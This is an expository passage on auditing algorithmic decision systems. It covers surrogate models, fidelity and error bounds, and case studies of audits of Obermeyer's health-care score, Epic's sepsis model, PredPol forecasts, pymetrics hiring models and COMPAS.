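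To see how far out a plug-in estimate can be, let *d*_A and *d*_B be the shares of each group on which *f* and *g* disagree. The error in group A's approval rate is the average of *g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) over the group. This difference is 0 wherever the two agree and either 1 or −1 wherever they don't, so its average is between −*d*_A and *d*_A. The same goes for group B, and therefore

error in the gap ≤ *d*_A + *d*_B

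In the example the bound is 0 + 15 points, which is exactly the error. An auditor who knows only the overall fidelity can use a cruder bound that Yan and Zhang prove:

error in the gap ≤ overall disagreement / smaller group's share of the pool

Here that is 1.5% / 10%, again 15 points. The error can also go the other way. If *g* instead refused 150 people in group B whom the model approves, its fidelity would still be 98.5%, but the estimated gap would be 30 points. Overall fidelity alone guarantees an error of at most 1 point only if *g* disagrees with the model on no more than 10 of the 10,000 applicants.

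Low fidelity doesn't always spoil the estimate. If *g* wrongly approves 10% of each group and wrongly refuses another 10%, it agrees with the model on only 80% of applicants, but the errors cancel within each group and the estimated gap is right.

The 98.5% case is contrived, but ordinary fitting could produce it. Suppose the model scores everybody on income and debt, then lowers the scores of people in certain postcodes where only members of group B live. An auditor who leaves postcode out of her surrogate will get a rule that fits the 9,000 people in group A and is wrong about exactly those people whose scores were lowered. Ajarra and Basu warn more generally that reconstruction ignores group membership and may therefore be less accurate for some groups. A random set of 500 queries would include only about 50 people from group B.

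If the auditor compares *f* and *g* on 100 random applicants, she has a 22% chance of finding no disagreement and missing the problem. With 100 random applicants from group B, she is practically certain to find disagreement, so she should measure fidelity separately in each group.

### Correcting the estimate

She can also measure the surrogate's average error and subtract it. For each group,

corrected rate = average of *g* over the whole group + average of *f* − *g* over a fresh random sample of the group

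For group B, the first term is 60%. In the sample, *f* − *g* is −1 for about 15% of people and 0 for the rest, so the second term is about −15 points and the corrected rate is about 45%. Group A needs no correction. The estimated gap between the groups is 15 points, give or take the sampling error.

A random sample without a surrogate would also give 15 points on average, but with a larger sampling error for the same number of queries. Each decision in group B has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The variance of *f* − *g* in that group is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, so the corrected estimate needs about half as many queries there for the same precision. In group A the variance of *f* − *g* is zero.

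Suppose 250 of her 500 queries are enough to fit a surrogate this good. She uses the other 250 for the correction, half in each group, and the margin of error is about 6 points. If she used all 500 for plain sampling, it would be almost 9. But she can't count on this improvement beforehand, and she should be wary of a sample that shows no disagreement. If *f* and *g* agree on all 125 people sampled from group A, the usual formula gives a margin of zero for that group, but they could still disagree on 2.4% of it.

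The sample has to be fresh because a flexible surrogate may reproduce the replies used to fit it almost perfectly. On those replies *f* − *g*, and therefore the correction, would be close to zero, however poor *g* was elsewhere. The sample also has to be random because, although queries chosen where *g* was least certain help improve *g*, the errors there are not typical of the group.

A bad surrogate can make the corrected estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it. If *g* approved people by tossing a coin, the variance in group B would be about 0.5, twice that of plain sampling. To guard against this, the auditor can multiply *g* by a factor λ in both terms of the estimate. In the 98.5% example, the best λ is 0.75, which lowers the variance slightly further, to about 0.11. For a coin-tossing *g*, the best λ is zero, which reduces the method to plain sampling.

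The same approach can help when the auditor has every decision but lacks many of the outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small sample of known outcomes with a model that fills in the rest. In its simulations, richer models generally helped if the sample was large enough to support them.

### Inputs unlike the ones queried

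The correction works for averages over the pool the auditor samples from. It doesn't make *g* more accurate for a single applicant or for a different population. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note that fitted models mostly perform worse on data distributed differently from their training data. They also note that image classifiers are often highly confident about images unlike any in their training data, so a surrogate's confident prediction doesn't prove that the input resembles the data it was trained on.

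Suppose the lender's model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for every $10,000 of income up to $50,000, and nothing after that. If all the auditor's queries have incomes below $50,000, a straight-line surrogate fits the replies perfectly. But at an income of $150,000, the surrogate's log-odds would be 5 higher than the model's. If the model gave an applicant with that income a 50% chance of repaying, the surrogate's estimate would be over 99%.

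A surrogate's fidelity can depend heavily on the inputs used to measure it. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree that detects spam, one copy agreed with the original on 100% of randomly generated inputs but on only 87% of real emails. For a tree fitted to a survey about steak, agreement was lower on random inputs (86%) than on real ones (92%).

One way to look for such trouble is to fit several surrogates and send queries where their predictions differ. Houben and colleagues list this as one of the few strategies for choosing training data that have proved workable with large networks. The method won't help with the income example if every surrogate is a straight line, because they will all be wrong in the same way. The auditor would do better to include a tree or a model with a hinge term, or to query a few very high incomes.

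### Surrogates that fit equally well

Even on familiar data, surrogates with almost the same fidelity may use different variables. Suppose the lender's model scores people on income alone, and income and savings have a correlation of 0.98 among the applicants. A linear surrogate that uses only savings would have an R² of 0.98², or about 0.96. An auditor who read its formula would conclude that the model rewards savings, but a refused applicant who saved more because of this would get the same score.

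Fitting both inputs together doesn't fully solve the problem. Unless the surrogate has exactly the right form, some error remains and acts like noise in the estimates of the weights. With a correlation of 0.98, each weight is about five times as uncertain as it would be with unrelated inputs, so the auditor would need about 25 times as many queries for the same precision. The combined effect of income and savings is much easier to estimate, so the surrogate can predict well even if its formula is misleading.

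As in the earlier example of postcode and group, the auditor can use queries to separate two correlated features, here income and savings. A handful of applications is enough, some with high incomes and no savings and others with low incomes and large savings. If only the first kind get high scores, the system is relying on income rather than savings.

### Explaining one decision

A local surrogate, such as one made by LIME, has an easier task because it only has to match the system near one applicant, but the auditor must decide how wide an area to cover. Suppose an applicant to the model that stops rewarding income at $50,000 earns $48,000 and falls short of the cut-off by 0.2 in log-odds. If the auditor varies her income by up to $1,000 either way, the surrogate's slope is 0.5 per $10,000, which suggests that she needs another $4,000. If the auditor varies it evenly by up to $20,000 either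 way, the slope is about 0.29, which suggests that she needs about $7,000. But the first $2,000 would add only 0.1 and any more would add nothing, so no income would be enough. A single query with an income of $60,000 would show that both estimates are wrong.

For an applicant far above the cut-off, a local surrogate fitted to decisions instead of scores may have slopes that are all zero, because the model approves every variation of her application. The model then appears to use none of her details.

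For a linear model, by contrast, an explanation of one decision can answer a question about all of them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model ever uses a particular input. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn a linear model of *d* inputs well enough grows in proportion to *d*. One query is enough if the provider also returns a counterfactual explanation, meaning the most similar input that would get the opposite decision, because the change from the original input to the counterfactual is always proportional to the model's weights. In the two-input example, the refused applicant with an income of $40,000 and a 30% debt ratio would need about $2,400 more income and a ratio about 2 points lower, in the same proportion as the weights of 0.5 and −0.4. If postcode were also an input and the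 explanation left it unchanged, its weight would have to be zero.

Other explanations help less. An anchor is a region around an input within which the decision stays the same. Yadav and colleagues show that anchors don't reduce the number of queries in the worst case, though typical anchors reduced it in their experiments. These results assume that the provider answers truthfully, and the one-query result also assumes that the model is linear.

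### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the same function as the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and one that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong for the other 10%. Rudin also argues that when the data consist of meaningful fields, as on a loan form, a model simple enough to read is often about as accurate as a black box, so people should use one from the start when the stakes are high.

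The lender's auditor can agree with nearly all of this, but the advice is for whoever chooses the model, and she doesn't choose it. Even a perfect copy would still be useful to her, because she has no access to the original. If a short formula reproduces almost all of the lender's decisions, that is some evidence for Rudin's view, because the lender could probably have used the formula instead.

The objection is serious when a finding rests on the surrogate alone. The 98.5% example gives good reason to distrust the claim "the model ignores postcode" when its only basis is that postcode is missing from the surrogate's formula. The objection matters much less if the auditor uses the surrogate to decide what to test. If two applications differ only in postcode and the lender's own model approves one and refuses the other, the finding holds even if the surrogate that led her to try them is inaccurate.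 The pair would also be stronger evidence in court. Le Merrer and colleagues, who take French law as their example, expect that evidence from a surrogate would carry little weight even if a judge admitted it.

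## Audits of deployed systems from stored scores and decisions

Some of the best-known audits of deployed systems used no surrogate model and few or no queries. Researchers or journalists obtained scores, forecasts or recommendations that a system had already produced and compared them with other records, such as patients' illnesses or reported crimes. The arithmetic was mostly simple, but it was harder to decide what to compare the outputs with and whether those records could be trusted.

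### A score that predicted costs instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use commercial risk scores to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used score with the records of a large academic hospital. The researchers worked with the hospital and had no contact with the score's manufacturer until they had finished. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

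The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

The score did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the gap because they knew, as outside auditors often don't, that the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs over the next year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an auditor who accepted cost as the right outcome would have found almost nothing wrong. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs averaged $1,801 a year less for Black patients, probably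 in part because they had more trouble getting care.

To see how much the target matters, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The models learned from what happened to patients rather than from the commercial score, so they were not surrogates. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
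|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The same study has a larger and better-known figure, in which the share of Black patients selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. To calculate it, the researchers took a white patient just above the cut-off, replaced him with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next pair were equally healthy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute the rise to a change of target. The swapping procedure uses race and each patient's actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance. The retrained models give a better idea of the effect of a new target alone, which would nearly double the share.

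The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were working on a version for general use. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit that takes the target as given can certify an unequal policy.

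### What counts as a case

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with record-keeping software, released a score used to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the score. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the University of Michigan's records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

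Patients developed sepsis in 7% of these stays. The score's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning a randomly chosen stay with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Random scores would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic itself and a pooled figure of 0.65 from three outside studies.

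Part of this disagreement was about how to decide who had sepsis. Epic had used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had just adopted it. The old version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. Across the sites, the area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version still raises many false alarms. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, only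 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

This study also had a problem with how it defined its outcome. It counted patients as having sepsis only if their organs were failing and staff had both ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised and treated a patient's sepsis, the study counted a correct warning about that patient as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which made the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. They found it reassuring that recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, and that the old version had already been sending alerts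 at every site.

The new version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. They made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where they made up 30%, a cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

### Forecasts that may change the outcome

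PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold police departments daily forecasts of where crimes would occur. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo, used more than 5.9 million of these forecasts, which the reporters found on an unsecured server. They compared the locations with census data for 38 jurisdictions. The Markup found that in 20 of them, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods that got fewer forecasts than the median or none at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven.

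These figures show whose neighbourhoods the software singled out, but not whether its forecasts were correct. Their accuracy is hard to check because the forecasts are meant to send officers to the scene. If officers go and no crime occurs, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. The reporters therefore needed to know where officers had been, and only the police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, gave them enough of this data.

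The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares Plainfield's forecasts from February to December 2018 with its crime reports. Plainfield was an unusually good test because officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 forecast locations, and the department said even those visits were coincidences, since it never used the software to direct patrols. The reporters removed those 129 forecasts and counted each of the others as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and shift. To be generous, they used boxes 600 feet wide instead of the company's 500.

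Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts were correct, which is under 0.5%. The success rate was bound to be low because there were about 70 forecasts for every reported crime of the relevant types. If each of those 336 crimes had matched one forecast, the rate would still have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that matched a forecast is more informative, and it was 10%, or 34 of the 336. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking places on a map at random. A tougher comparison would be with a simple rule, such as sending officers to last month's busiest blocks.

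The reporters could count only crimes that people had reported, and in a 2019 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, only 41% of victims of violent crime had gone to the police. For robberies and serious assaults, 32 of 5,722 forecasts (0.6%) were correct. If unreported crimes matched the forecasts as often as reported ones did, the true rate would be about 1.4%, so under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain the software's low accuracy. Under-reporting would matter more in a comparison between neighbourhoods, because reporting rates differ between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues note that recorded crime also reflects how closely the police watch some groups.

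Plainfield had already stopped using the software and Geolitica was about to close, so this audit should not be credited with ending the software's use. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the company did not respond to the findings.

### People the system turned away

The hospital usually has a record of whether a patient later fell ill, even if the health-care score did not select that patient, but lenders and employers rarely learn what would have happened to the people they rejected.

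Suppose that 90% of the borrowers the lender approved last year in each group repay their loans, or 4,860 people in group A and 405 in group B. The auditor wants to know what share of reliable borrowers the model approved in each group. This depends on how many of the 3,600 people refused in group A and the 550 refused in group B would have repaid, which the auditor cannot determine from the lender's file. If 30% of those refused in each group would have repaid, the model approved 82% of reliable borrowers in group A and 71% in group B. But if the share in group B was only 10%, the model approved 88% of reliable borrowers there, more than in group A.

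To settle the question, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and record how many repay. A hundred such loans in group B would be enough to estimate the repayment rate among that group's refused applicants to within about 10 percentage points. Few lenders would volunteer for this, so auditors often have to give a range for the rate or look for the refused applicants in another lender's records.

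The recorded outcomes may also be biased. In the lender's file, 45 of the 450 approved borrowers in group B were recorded as defaulting. Suppose 27 of them only paid late, and branch staff would have excused this in group A. By group A's standard, 96% of group B's approved borrowers repaid, compared with 90% of group A's. That would be some evidence that the model held group B to a higher standard, which can't be seen in the original labels.

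### Gaps that pooling hides or creates

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model for each job uses the results to recommend each applicant or not. Employers are unlikely to consider anybody the model doesn't recommend. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement required the researchers to protect company secrets, but it did not allow pymetrics to edit or veto their work.

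Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found no ratio low enough to raise concern. But under US guidelines, each job is assessed separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found that 10.6% of positions had an impact ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group for each of these jobs, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

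With hundreds of positions to test, some will fail by chance. The 10.6% figure is corrected for this, and the uncorrected share is 17.6%. Grouping jobs by occupation still hid failures in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but about one in six of those positions failed even after the correction.

Bana, one of the study's authors, explains in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that a model could select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. Pooling can also create a gap that no single product has. Last year's figures for the lender could have arisen like this:

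| | Group A: applied | Group A: approved | Group B: applied | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 5,400 | 4,320 (80%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Home loans | 3,600 | 1,080 (30%) | 700 | 210 (30%) |
| All loans | 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

The lender treats the groups alike for each type of loan, and the whole 15-point gap arises because group B applies more often for the type that is harder to get. This doesn't necessarily clear the lender, since its staff may be steering people in group B towards home loans, but an auditor would look for that in the branches rather than in the model.

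Pooling across sites causes a similar problem. Michigan needed a cut-off score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that borrowed another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected.

In the hiring study, about 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the analysis excluded positions where too few applicants did state it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount the people affected. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot say whether the models chose well. Adverse impact of this kind can start a legal investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

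The study's first recommendation is that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact separately for each position. The worked example in New York City's rule appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers, so a vendor could follow it and pass while many of its clients' positions fail. Bana told Dunham that the legal risk falls mostly on the employer, in this case the vendor's client.

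### Why auditors need real cases

An auditor who could query the health-care score and changed only a patient's race would find no effect, because race is not an input. The same is true of the hiring models, whose only inputs are data on how people play the games. The disparities arise because the inputs differ between real groups of people, and an auditor who invents the inputs has to guess those differences. With enough queries, she could learn exactly how the health-care score responds to past spending and still not know that Black patients spend less when equally ill.

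Queries alone also cannot measure the accuracy of a sepsis warning score, because nobody can check whether invented patients developed sepsis. Queries to a model cannot show what people do with its output either. In the health-care study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, so doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Auditors can also use stored records to check the answers a provider gives during an audit.

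Stored records and new queries complement each other when the system can score old cases again. Among people who had applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. The records could not show whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs or would have been rejected for any job. So Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 past applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. They got usable results for 939 people, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models.

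## Surrogates fitted to stored scores, and the dispute over COMPAS

An auditor who cannot get new scores can still fit a surrogate to stored ones. Several groups have done this for COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of committing another crime. They used largely the same records but disagreed about whether the score depends on race, mainly because they chose different surrogates.

Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, keeps the scoring formula secret. The software combines a defendant's age, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire into a raw score, then converts this to a whole number from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

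### The Broward County records

The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS in 2016 with records from Broward County, Florida, where officials used the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters got the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched each person to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

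Researchers who study algorithmic fairness now commonly use such records to compare methods. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticises this practice, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a data-processing mistake in the file's two-year outcomes.

ProPublica treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk" and compared the labels with what people went on to do:

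| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, the score wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

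Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and argued that COMPAS met a different standard, predictive parity, under which a higher-risk label is right about equally often in each group. ProPublica's own table gives some support to this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that label reoffended. Northpointe also objected that merging medium with high scores inflated the false alarms. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity was starker when only high scores were counted, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get a false alarm.

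Both sides' figures can be right because the groups reoffended at different rates in this file, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. For each group,

false-alarm rate = (reoffenders / non-reoffenders) × share of reoffenders labelled higher risk × (wrong higher-risk labels / right ones)

Even if the score had caught 62% of reoffenders in both groups, and 61% of its higher-risk labels had been right in both, it would still have given a higher-risk label to 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. Fitting a surrogate cannot settle which comparison matters, because that is a question about fairness, but it might show whether defendants of different races with the same record get different scores.

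### A regression with three age bands

ProPublica tested this by fitting a logistic regression to the labels of 6,172 defendants. The regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, although ProPublica did not call it one. It uses race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years to predict whether a defendant gets a higher-risk label. Being Black rather than white added 0.477 to the log-odds of a higher-risk label, each prior offence added 0.269, and being under 25 rather than between 25 and 45 added 1.308.

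ProPublica wrote that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The coefficients give this figure for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His chance of a higher-risk label is about 18% if he is white and about 26% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the Black defendant is only about 26% more likely to get the label, though the gap in percentage points is larger.

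ProPublica's regression included whether each person later reoffended, which COMPAS could not have known when it scored them. ProPublica included this input to compare people who had similar records and later behaved alike. The comparison is reasonable, but a regression that uses this input could not have been COMPAS's actual formula. Critics later focused mainly on the regression's three broad age bands.

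### Comparing the score with what happened

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for files like this one, which contain scores and outcomes but give no way to query the system. They begin by fitting an additive surrogate to the scores:

*g*(*x*) = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + … 

Each *h* is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, adds to the score at each of its values. The curves have no preset shape because they are built from many small decision trees rather than a fixed formula. A version with interactions also includes terms for pairs of inputs. The fitting procedure minimizes the average squared difference between *g* and the real scores.

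Next, Tan and colleagues fit an outcome model of the same form to the same people. It predicts who actually reoffended and never uses the scores. They then subtract its curve for each input from the surrogate's curve for that input. If the surrogate's curve is higher for women, for example, the score seems to rate women as riskier than their later arrests justify. They refit both models on many subsets of the data to get a margin of error for each difference.

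The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same scale, so Tan and colleagues checked whether the log-odds of the outcome rose linearly with the score. The relationship was linear for COMPAS. For a Chicago police score, the log-odds were nearly flat below 350 and then rose sharply, so the team transformed that score before fitting the surrogate.

The method was tested on two scores whose inputs were known. The first was a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. A surrogate with 40 inputs, fitted to the formula's scores for 126,457 stops, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs a weight of 0.

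The Chicago score rates people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 fields of data and said the score used only eight of them. The surrogate's curves were flat for the other eight, which include race and sex. The outcome model's curves for these fields were not flat, so the police could have used them to predict shootings but apparently chose not to.

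These results are encouraging, but both tests were easier than COMPAS. The weapon formula is itself additive, and the file contained the inputs that mattered each time.

The comparison can also reveal things an auditor did not think to look for. At Lending Club, an online lender, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008 than for later ones. This effect was much weaker in the surrogate for the lender's ratings than in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its ratings during the housing crisis.

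### Age, race and gender

For COMPAS, the two models gave closely similar results for the number of prior offences and for ages between 20 and 70. The surrogate gave the youngest defendants, aged 18 and 19, low scores, while the outcome model put their risk at its highest. The models also differed for people over 70. Only 3% of the people in the file were aged 18 to 20, and only 0.5% were over 70.

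The surrogate gave Black defendants higher risk scores, and white defendants lower ones, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. The result also doesn't mean that COMPAS takes race as an input. They deliberately include race in the surrogate even when the audited system may not use it, so that the curve for race can pick up the effect of other inputs that differ between groups.

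The surrogate rated women as riskier than the outcome model did, and men as less risky. This is the best supported of the three findings, because ProPublica had found the same pattern without a surrogate. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Signs of missing inputs

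ProPublica's file lacks most of the questionnaire answers, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for such gaps. Suppose COMPAS uses drug problems, which also help predict reoffending, but the file omits them. The surrogate will then make large errors in predicting the scores of people whose drug problems are unusual for their age and criminal record. The outcome model will tend to make large errors for the same people, so the two models' errors will be correlated. The table gives the surrogate's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) and the 95% interval for this correlation.

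| Audited score | Correlation of errors | Typical error of the surrogate | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 2.01 | 1–10 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | 2.60 | 2–36 |
| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 17.2 | 0–500 |
| Weapon formula | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0–5 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear correlation. It is small and may not be due to missing inputs, because two models of the same form could make similar errors if neither can represent some combination of inputs that matters to both the score and the outcome. A correlation of zero would not prove that the file was complete, since the test cannot detect an input that affects the score but does not help predict reoffending.

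The surrogate's poor fidelity is more persuasive. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 2.9. An error of 2 would then correspond to an R² of only about 0.5. An error that size can also turn a medium score of 5 into a low score of 3. More flexible surrogates did no better. Adding interactions gave an error of 2.00, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent complex interactions, gave 2.02.

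Training the surrogate on more data barely reduced its error. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people in the file who had scores but no recorded outcomes. Adding them to the training data lowered the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. If a shortage of training data had caused the error, these changes should have had a larger effect. The most likely explanation is that COMPAS uses information that the file does not contain.

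This weakens the findings on age and race. As in the earlier example of income and savings, a surrogate may attribute the effect of one input to another that is correlated with it, and here the auditor cannot query the model to separate them.

### Looking for the lowest score at each age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work around the missing inputs. They started from the formula for the violent recidivism score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales. The subscales cover the person's history of violence, history of breaking rules such as probation terms, and work and education. The general recidivism score has a similar structure, with subscales for criminal involvement, work and education, and drug use, and neither score uses race as an input.

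The subscales behind the general score use 26 items. Even with extra records from the county, Rudin and colleagues had data for only the four on criminal involvement, not the 12 on work and education or the 10 on drug use.

Their method relies on the lowest raw score at each age. According to the guide, the two age inputs can lower a score and all other inputs can only raise it. Suppose the 30-year-old with the lowest raw score in the file scored −1.86. If that person was first arrested at 30 and had nothing on any subscale that adds to the score, then −1.86 is the contribution of age alone. Other 30-year-olds may score higher for reasons the file does not record, but those reasons cannot lower the minimum.

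The minimums fall steeply with age at first and then flatten, so the formula is not linear in age. For the general score, each additional year lowers the minimum by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

This method assumes that the formula is a sum of separate terms and that, at most ages, somebody in the file has the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could only partly check these assumptions. They found people with no criminal history at most ages, but could not tell whether any of them also had the lowest values for work, education and drug use.

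Rudin and colleagues' curve shows age adding most to the score at 18 and 19, whereas the surrogate that Tan and colleagues fitted gave people of those ages low scores. Both could be right, because the surrogate follows average scores and the curve follows minimums. Teenagers could have a higher minimum but a lower average than people in their mid-twenties if the missing items add little to most teenagers' scores and a lot to the older group's. Alternatively, every teenager in the file may have had some trouble with work or school, in which case the minimum would overstate the effect of being young.

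### Whether any dependence on race remains

The shape of the age curve matters because Black defendants in the file are younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. ProPublica's regression puts both ages in the same band and so treats them as equal. On the curve from Rudin and colleagues, the raw score of a 27-year-old is about 0.34 higher than that of a 33-year-old with the same record. A regression that does not account for this difference may attribute some of it to race.

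Age also accounts for part of the gap in error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false-alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS.

To look for a remaining effect of race, they subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly. For the general score, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with the best flexible model. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, and that any other dependence is at most weak.

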